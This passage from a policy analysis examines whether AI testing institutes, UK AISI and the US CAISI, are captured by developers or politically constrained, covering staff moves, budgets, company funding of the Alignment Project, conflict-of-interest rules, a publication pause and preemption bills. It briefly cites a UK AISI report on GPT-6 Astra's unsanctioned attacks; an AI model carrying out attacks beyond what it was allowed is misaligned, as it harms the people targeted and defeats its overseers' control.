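This is unusually direct evidence of the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture, since people rarely notice it in themselves. But it is only one man's recollection, and he changed his mind while working at the institute. Rules about shares or waiting periods would not have corrected his assumption, which was about what research was worth doing and not about favoring DeepMind. Colleagues from universities or the intelligence agencies would have been more likely to question it than colleagues from another AI company.

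A list of staff moves can show that someone had an opportunity to influence an institute, but not that they used it. Kelly directed the American institute when it signed its agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, and Anthropic later hired her. That sequence would look the same whether she had favored the company, been fair, or never thought of working there. The list also leaves out sources of influence other than job changes, such as a friendship between a tester and a company engineer.

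Comparing decisions would provide better evidence. If former OpenAI employees consistently wrote milder reports on OpenAI's models than their colleagues did, that would be hard to explain without bias. Published reports seldom show who settled the wording, so they can't be used to make this comparison. The most visible case is at least mildly reassuring, since UK AISI's bluntest report on a partner's model was about GPT-6 Astra, made by Leung's former employer.

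### The pay gap and the hope of a better job

New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for the vast majority of US government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also own shares in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to hire them.

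A pay gap this large gives testers a reason to care what developers think of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that a government tester earns $200,000 and could earn $1 million at a developer. If a harsh public report lowered the tester's chance of an offer by five percentage points, the tester would lose an expected $40,000 for each year in the new job, a fifth of the government salary.

The hope of a job at a developer can also benefit the public by giving testers a reason to look hard for flaws, since a developer that wants good security staff might well hire the tester who found its worst one. However, a tester can show that skill in a private report. Publishing the flaw adds little evidence of skill and may annoy the developer, so the hope of a job is more likely to weaken what an institute publishes than what it finds.

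### What the institutes can afford

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Transformer reports about $15 million for CAISI and almost six times as much for UK AISI. The figures differ mainly because Transformer includes half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, which fits both comparisons fairly well.

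CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation would pay 50 people $200,000 each and leave nothing for computers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that building an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer can spend ten times CAISI's annual appropriation on one model. Testing a finished model is far cheaper, but a serious program still needs millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, which would take up a large part of CAISI's budget. Computing costs constrain UK AISI less because it has priority access to public computers in a British program worth more than £1.5 billion.

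Using a commercial model costs money even when an institute has access to public computers, because the model runs on its developer's servers. GPT-6 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy simulation cost $429. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $429,000, which is over 4% of CAISI's appropriation but only about 0.5% of UK AISI's budget. Free credits from a developer would therefore be worth much more to CAISI than to UK AISI.

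Such credits could shape research even if they came with no conditions. Researchers with free access to one company's models will tend to study those models, and to choose questions they can answer by prompting, since credits do not let them inspect a model's internal workings or training data. The company may receive more scrutiny as a result, but it can reduce that scrutiny later by letting the credits run out, which would attract less attention than refusing a pre-deployment test.

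A small budget can make an institute less useful even if nobody has captured it. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. Funding may partly explain the difference, though companies choose what goes into their system cards.

Developers do not appear to be keeping CAISI short of money. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which would be an odd request from a company trying to avoid scrutiny. But a better-funded institute without legal powers could also provide the kind of nominal supervision that Olney recommended to the railroads.

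### Company money in the Alignment Project

UK AISI also accepts money from companies for the Alignment Project, a research fund it leads. The fund pays outside researchers to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic, another founding backer, would provide computing resources.

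The first round drew more than 800 applications. Irving, whose team reviewed them, wrote on social media that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. In February 2026 the project announced another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million. Microsoft joined at the same time. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the size of OpenAI's contribution but not Microsoft's, and the launch announcement did not give Anthropic's.

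OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. Its $7.5 million grant equals three-quarters of CAISI's annual appropriation. The grant helped fill a gap in public funding for UK AISI, which tests OpenAI's models.

The companies' influence over individual grants depends on how the project chose which proposals to fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages. Reviewers first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team. Applicants who passed then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the revised proposals. Under the guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions.

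That clause would have allowed Anthropic or Amazon to influence which projects won funding. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* mentions only expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which chose 60 of 101 shortlisted proposals. It does not name the board's members or state whether any funder submitted scores.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. This is plausible, since the institute had reviewed the applications before OpenAI joined, but it does not show whether earlier backers influenced the selection.

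Some of the fund's advisers have potential conflicts of interest through ties to AI companies or, in one case, to a nonprofit that won a grant. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus". They include Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, whom the government lists as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and Transformer identified as a member of OpenAI's board. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio advises both the project and UK AISI, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, was one of the 60 winners. The grant announcement does not mention whether he stepped aside from that decision.

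The winning projects do not seem to have been chosen to suit the companies. LawZero is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible in the part that checks hypotheses, while the companies are building increasingly capable agents. A Stanford University project on making training more predictable could help developers more directly, since it will also test a change that might speed up training. Influence is easier to see in the fund's scope. The fund covers research that developers need anyway, but neither it nor the Google DeepMind partnership covers whether developers have kept their promises.

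The grant also did not stop UK AISI from publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra seven months later. By then OpenAI had little left to withdraw from the first round, but the institute could still have hoped for more in the second, which the government had promised for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

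### Conflict-of-interest rules in force

The best-documented safeguards are those for Hogarth, a technology investor who owned shares in several AI companies when he became chair in June 2023. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his holdings in Anthropic and in two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although officials had not considered it a conflict. He sold the shares at their value on the date he became chair, so he could not profit from later events, including his own decisions. He kept a stake in Stability AI, under arrangements that prevent him from gaining personally from it.

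Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope or in government purchases from companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside businesses. The terms are strict, especially the fixed price. But the government first published the register in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment, so for most of that time outsiders had only a general promise that he would sell his holdings.

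The register exists because a code of conduct requires people appointed to public boards to declare their interests. Employees come under other rules. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, including matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. Senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, but they may work for a company that it tests. In Britain, the government can impose conditions or a waiting period on some civil servants who leave for outside jobs.

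None of these rules covers a tester who hopes for an offer but has not begun to negotiate. Outsiders also struggle to check whether staff comply, because most federal employees who declare their finances do so confidentially. AISI lists its leaders' former employers on its website but does not say whether the leaders still own shares in them.

Formal controls may not be enough to keep public confidence, as a recent British case shows. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's AI adviser, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that also backs the Alignment Project. In 2026 he took a job leading Anthropic's work with governments outside North America and planned to remain chair of ARIA, which was already an Anthropic customer.

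The responsible department had approved controls to separate the two roles, and Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, nonetheless called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The arrangement had ended within five days of reaching Parliament, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA does not test models for the government, but the chair of an institute that does would face at least as strong an objection if they joined a developer.

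### The removal of Collin Burns

The US government dealt with a similar tie more abruptly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job before he lost it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Goldman wrote that the government dismissed Burns after he had started, and that unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them of his appointment. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, partly out of dislike of Anthropic.

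One can defend removing Burns as protection from capture. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview about two weeks earlier, and CAISI's director would have had to help the government judge how dangerous it was. Selling his shares would not have ended any loyalty he felt to recent colleagues. Recusing himself from every matter involving Anthropic would have kept him out of some of the center's most important work.

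The other explanation is hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including Kelly, may also have damaged its relations with Trump's technology advisers.

Hostility fits the evidence better than an attempt to prevent capture. The department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and the reported explanations concern a change of direction and a failure to inform officials, not a conflict of interest. None of the three accounts mentions an offer to let him sell shares or step aside from decisions about Anthropic. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, kept his post. A rule meant to prevent capture would apply to recent employees of every developer and set a waiting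 period.

Burns still had a conflict of interest. He might have been too gentle with Anthropic, or he might have been harder on it than anyone else because he knew where to look. He was removed before he had a record that could show which. His removal also left CAISI without a director who had recent knowledge of how Anthropic built its models, just as the government was trying to understand one of them. Fall, who had no such background, resigned after three months, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

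## When governments restrict what an institute may say

Burns's removal was the first of several interventions in CAISI in 2026. Over the next seven months, journalists and legislators reported that officials had deleted a public notice about CAISI's testing agreements, told it to stop publishing assessments of AI models, and brought its staff closer to the White House. These are signs of political control rather than capture by developers, but either can keep bad news about a company from the public.

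### The deleted page

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the afternoon of 11 May the page with the announcement was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Transformer wrote in July that the department had given no explanation.

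The deletion hid little, because Axios had reported the agreements on the day of the announcement and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* described the promises on the missing page, including tests for weaknesses to cyberattack and for the risk of military misuse. Pages also disappear from government websites for routine reasons, so the deletion alone is weak evidence that anyone wanted to silence CAISI.

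### The June instruction

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order on frontier models that the president had signed a week earlier. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

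The White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had told CAISI to stop publishing. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Several later accounts mention the pause, but they add little independent confirmation. Two members of Congress cited the Journal when they wrote to the administration about it, and Transformer stated the pause as fact without giving a source. Nobody appears to have published the instruction, so outsiders do not know its wording or which models it covered.

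Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent the first of those letters on 26 June. He addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and copied the chief of staff, the director of the NSA and three cabinet secretaries. The headline on his press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is firmer than the letter, which asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". Budd set no deadline and did not ask who had given the instruction or why.

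He also supported the NSA's new role in testing and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued mainly that publication helps American researchers and lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He belongs to the president's party and shares its aim of beating China, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan.

### What CAISI published after the instruction

CAISI resumed publishing model assessments within six weeks. It finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

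According to the Journal, the pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, but they did not finish the required testing framework until August. Officials must therefore have lifted the pause early, made exceptions, or never applied it to reports on Chinese models.

A pause limited to American models would fit the officials' reported worry about Anthropic's Mythos. But it cannot have covered every result about American models, because CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 gives hacking scores for three of them, including Mythos Preview.

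Alternatively, officials may have decided case by case and allowed the reports they found useful. A post on the social-media app Damus (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick citing the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that "the United States continues to lead in frontier AI". His enthusiasm for the finished report does not show that officials allowed it because they found it useful. Britain's involvement might also have made that assessment harder to stop, since UK AISI could have published its own results, but this would not explain the GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI produced alone.

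The publication record looks much the same before and after the instruction, so it cannot settle the question. CAISI had not devoted a public report to an American model since December 2024, a year and a half before the Journal's story. The June instruction did not cause that gap, though it may have prolonged it. It may have stopped a report on a partner's model if CAISI was preparing one in June, but otherwise it may have had almost no effect on what the public learned. A list of the reports that CAISI drafted but did not release would show which of these happened, even without the results.

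CAISI's reports on Chinese models actually became more frequent. It published none between December 2025 and May 2026, then three between mid-July and September.

### Fall's resignation

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns as director, resigned on 20 July, three months into the job. Two named Commerce Department spokespeople confirmed the resignation to Axios, which makes it the best-documented event of the year at CAISI, but neither gave a reason. An unnamed department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

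If so, his departure may have had nothing to do with the pause, but it left CAISI without a permanent head. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, yet the post was still vacant in November. Meanwhile Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks before Fall resigned, also served as acting head of CAISI. An acting head with another agency to run is presumably less able to press for the release of an awkward report.

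### Khanna's letter and the missing censorship results

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the department's reasons for the deleted page, the publication block and the changes of director, and requested answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). No reply from Lutnick appears to be public.

Khanna's evidence varies in quality. He wrote in one passage that Fall had resigned, and in another that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The two articles about CAISI that he cited for the second statement do not support the claim that Fall was ousted. The Journal's story appeared six weeks before Fall left, and Transformer's analysis describes him as still in charge.

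Khanna's claim that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship in Chinese models was better supported. He cited press reports, but readers can check the claim against CAISI's own publications. NIST's 2025 reports on DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking both covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it.

CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2 and was running it on its own cloud servers, so it could have asked the model about Chinese politics as easily as about biology. Practical obstacles therefore do not explain why it left out the political questions. Their absence from the Kimi K3 assessment is weaker evidence, since that assessment covered only hacking.

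The change may also have come before the June instruction. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes the May evaluation in terms of the model's capabilities and does not mention censorship. If CAISI had already dropped the subject by then, the later pause does not explain the change.

It is also unclear whether CAISI stopped testing for censorship or still tests for it and keeps the results private. Khanna's letter is consistent with both, since he objected to the missing results and asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. American developers had little reason to want this subject dropped, because the results embarrassed their Chinese competitors. The omission is therefore an example of an institute no longer publishing findings about companies, without any apparent benefit to its partners.

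### The request to report to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version ABC News carried relied on two former government officials who knew of continuing conversations about the arrangement. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The story did not identify the office or the person who made the request.

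The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but sent a statement about the president's new AI task force, a report he had commissioned on risks, and American leadership. The story also said the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. NIST's list includes the assessments of Chinese models and also practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, issued under the name the center adopted in autumn.

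The table below compares the evidence for each event.

| Event | Basis | Administration's response |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the page on the May agreements | Reuters checked the website | No immediate comment; no reason given |
| Instruction to pause public reports | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal | A general statement that neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Fall's resignation | Two named spokespeople | Confirmed; an unnamed official called the post temporary |
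| End of censorship results | CAISI's published reports | No public reply to Khanna |
| Request to report to the White House | Two unnamed former officials | Specific questions unanswered |

The instruction and the request would be the most direct evidence of political control, but the reports of both rely on anonymous sources. Officials had good opportunities to deny the reports and did not, which makes the reports more credible. The details may still be wrong, because a press office may decline to discuss an inaccurate story as readily as an accurate one.

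### The administration's reasons

The administration has not publicly explained the pause, but the reporting suggests a national security defense. The Journal reported that the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The June order had just told agencies to build classified hacking tests and, as Budd's letter noted, let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If CAISI had kept publishing its hacking results, it might have disclosed something that another agency was about to classify, so a short pause to settle the rules would have been reasonable.

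This defense could justify withholding a method of attack or the hacking scores of an unreleased model, but it hardly applies to a list of companies with testing agreements or the date a developer supplied a model. The GLM-5.2 report also shows that officials did not regard every hacking score as too dangerous to publish. However, UK AISI had already published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by then, so scores for those models gave attackers little new information.

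Huston's phrase "whole-of-government" suggests another possible reason. Several agencies now shared the work and needed to coordinate what they published. But the agencies were not cooperating smoothly. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported later in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. An official in such a dispute might want to stop a rival office from publishing even if its reports posed no danger and no company had complained.

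Some people also think that bringing CAISI closer to the White House could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reported. CAISI could use both. Transformer found that it had been only peripherally involved in the government's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Its findings might have more influence if it had direct access to the president's staff.

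Influence that depends on an informal arrangement can disappear when people leave. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the president's new task force in October as having to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Susie Wiles, who coordinated AI policy for eight months as chief of staff, no longer holds that post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Informal arrangements also leave few records. Congress can ask for a written rule on who reviews CAISI's drafts, but it would struggle to reconstruct a series of telephone calls.

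More access to the White House also does not have to reduce what an institute publishes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press used as a comparison, is part of the executive branch and publishes its crash-test data. CAISI's independence depends on whether White House staff can delay or change a report, and nobody has disclosed whether the new arrangement lets them.

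### How political control could help developers

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. The story did not name these critics or give an example of a changed finding. The one critic it quoted by name, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, argued more generally that nonpartisan experts should make such policy.

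None of the reporting shows that a developer asked for the pause. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence of industry's intent, so the case for capture fails at that step. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report, which counts against a simple explanation based on industry pressure.

Press accounts of that request do not mention any wish for CAISI to publish more, which makes the request less reassuring than it first appears. OpenAI might simply have preferred scientists it had worked with for two years to a new process under the NSA. Its position is good evidence that it did not want CAISI weakened, but little evidence of whether it wanted CAISI's findings made public.

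Developers could benefit from the pause even if they had no part in it. An unfavorable finding about a partner company's model would stay private without the company having to threaten to cut off CAISI's access or object to a draft. Customers would be as uninformed as if the company had suppressed the report.

Political control could also make it easier for a company to suppress a report. Without it, a developer would have to persuade CAISI's scientists, who have professional reasons to resist. If White House officials can stop publication, the developer can go to them instead, and some companies already have their attention. Transformer reported that several business leaders helped shape the decision on Anthropic's models. Axios reported that Amazon contacted Bessent with its concerns about safety at Anthropic.

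The Amazon example also shows that companies can use this kind of access against another developer. An administration hostile to Anthropic might suppress a bad result about a favored company and publicize a similar one about Anthropic. Such political favoritism would protect only some of the partners, whereas capture by the whole industry should protect all of them. Outsiders could look for that difference if CAISI published reports on several American developers, but it currently publishes on none of them.

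### Whether UK AISI is better protected

UK AISI is also part of a ministry, but it has continued to publish critical findings about partners' models. In July, soon after the American pause, it published a comparison that named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and in September it published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. No comparable instruction from a British minister is publicly known.

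The British institute also seems to have gained influence without losing its ability to speak publicly. Transformer judged that it had more influence across government than CAISI. Leung's roles at the institute and in Downing Street suggest that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish bad news about a developer.

UK AISI's protection from government restrictions on what it says seems to come more from habit, money and ministers' goodwill than from law. It has a larger budget than CAISI and more than three times the staff, which would make it harder to sideline. But it has no basis in statute, and a minister could probably pause its reports without Parliament's permission.

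## Offers of federal testing in exchange for relief from state AI laws

An act of Congress could give CAISI the firm legal basis that neither institute has. The most complete proposal for such an act, a House draft from June 2026, would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development. Since early 2025, AI companies have suggested similar bargains, in which a developer submits to federal testing or auditing and in return is exempt from some state AI laws.

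### The state duties at stake

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 target the companies that build the most capable AI models. The three state laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit those risks, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents.

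The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois differ mostly in detail, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California gives a developer 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine it up to $3 million for violations after the first. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028.

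These laws give the public some information that does not depend on an institute's relations with developers, though it can lack detail. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms.

### OpenAI's proposals of 2025

In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department, perhaps run by a reworked US AI Safety Institute. Companies would share models and knowledge with the government in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, among other benefits. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and argued that such rules would help China by burdening American companies.

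In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI proposed a version of this exchange that needed no act of Congress. California would treat a developer as meeting state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the American institute a year earlier, so it could have met California's requirements with that agreement, which the public could not read.

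Newsom signed SB 53 the next month with a much narrower concession. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident reporting rules in place of California's if they are roughly as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rules and then breaks them also violates SB 53. The law offers no relief in exchange for a voluntary testing agreement.

### From a moratorium to compulsory audits

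Congress first considered preempting state AI laws without requiring testing in return. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, and it imposed no requirements on developers in exchange.

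On 4 June 2026 two House members made a much larger offer in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted stronger oversight. Their draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models and put federal duties in their place. These duties resembled California's, but large developers would also have had to submit to an audit every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private expert body that the government licenses.

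CAISI would have licensed these bodies. The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it $100 million a year (ten times its current appropriation), and let it write binding rules. Government testing of the models themselves would have stayed voluntary, in a separate program.

Under the draft, CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear duty to act on the auditor's recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the audit provisions, the federal side of the bargain, would expire after three years too.

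The draft left unclear which state laws it would override. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A court might similarly decide that a state's chatbot law regulates AI development if a company can comply only by retraining a model. The draft could then preempt some child-safety laws as well as SB 53.

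*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that Obernolte and Trahan had narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. It preserves laws that protect minors and rules on how people use AI. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare existing duties.

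The bill also requires an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then restrict or suspend the model through a provisional order lasting 45 days or a final order lasting 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order only if there is a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.

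CAISI does not appear in the summary. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the IVOs, tasks the June draft had assigned to CAISI.

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. There was no sign of a vote by early December, and the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. The broader June draft does not appear to have advanced beyond discussion.

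### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it requires outside evaluators to assess developers' models. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

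The draft would also make a model harder to stop. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

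The draft would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a developer harder to get.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government had used export controls to force its Fable 5 model offline, without due process according to Bullock. A court hearing would make it harder for officials to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company they dislike. However, the FRONTIER Act offers similar protection with less delay, since the secretary can act first and justify the order afterwards.

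Anthropic soon retreated, calling its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed legislation that would include compulsory testing and auditing. On 7 December Amodei conceded in a social-media post that the draft's preemption was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text in a form that looked like a finished bill. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), which reproduced the post in Chinese, reported that he wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

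No revised text appears to be public. If Anthropic's next draft follows that principle, it will offer developers little relief from state laws in exchange for federal testing, because a developer that met the federal rules would still have to obey stricter state ones.

| | OpenAI's proposals, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
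|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing voluntary? | Yes | Government testing is; private audits are not | No, for large developers | No |
| Who tests? | The federal institute | Government program; licensed IVOs | Private auditors; licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Self-certified evaluators |
| Are results public? | No promise to publish | Audit reports go to the government | Redacted compliance audits are | No publication duty reported |
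| What follows a bad result? | Nothing specified | Possible referral to attorneys general; no clear duty to fix the problem | Commerce can restrict the model | Commerce must win a court order |
| Which state duties fall away? | Rules on frontier model security | Any that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | The same, plus states' power to suspend models |
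| Status in December 2026 | Not adopted, except for SB 53's clause on federal incident rules | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | No floor vote | Under revision |

### What a California developer would shed and gain

Under present law, a large developer bound by SB 53 gets no relief from its obligations by signing a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI. The next table shows what would be different if California had adopted the idea in OpenAI's August 2025 letter and accepted such an agreement as compliance.

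| Duty under SB 53 | After the agreement | What the developer would do for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Falls away | No known equivalent |
| Publish a report with each new model | Falls away | Provide models before and after release |
| Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Falls away | Share information on undisclosed terms |
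| Send the state summaries of risks from its own internal use of models | Falls away | No known equivalent |
| Tell staff about their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous channel | Unclear | No known equivalent |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | Falls away | No known penalty |

The developer would gain the testers' advice and take on some work to support them. CAISI would learn things about the model that no SB 53 report contains, especially if it got a version with reduced safeguards. The public would lose access to documents it can read now, and California could no longer fine the developer for breaking its own framework.

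Suppose thieves steal a model's weights, someone is injured as a result, and the developer discovers this on 1 March. Unless lives are still in imminent danger, SB 53 requires a report by 16 March. No public document sets a reporting deadline under the CAISI agreements. If such an agreement exempted the developer from the state duty and the developer withdrew on 2 March, California would need a rule that restored the duty at once and applied it to the theft. Otherwise the developer could use the agreement to avoid reporting and then leave.

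Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the same developer would still have to publish a framework and model reports, but it would disclose incidents to the federal government instead of California. It would also need an annual audit, which SB 53 does not require. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the law.

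Some companies would nonetheless lose state duties without taking on equivalent federal ones. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill instead sets a threshold of at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, plus a modest amount of revenue. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years would no longer have to publish a framework under state law, and would not have to under federal law either. It would still have to publish reports on new models and disclose critical incidents.

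### How a legal shield could soften the tests

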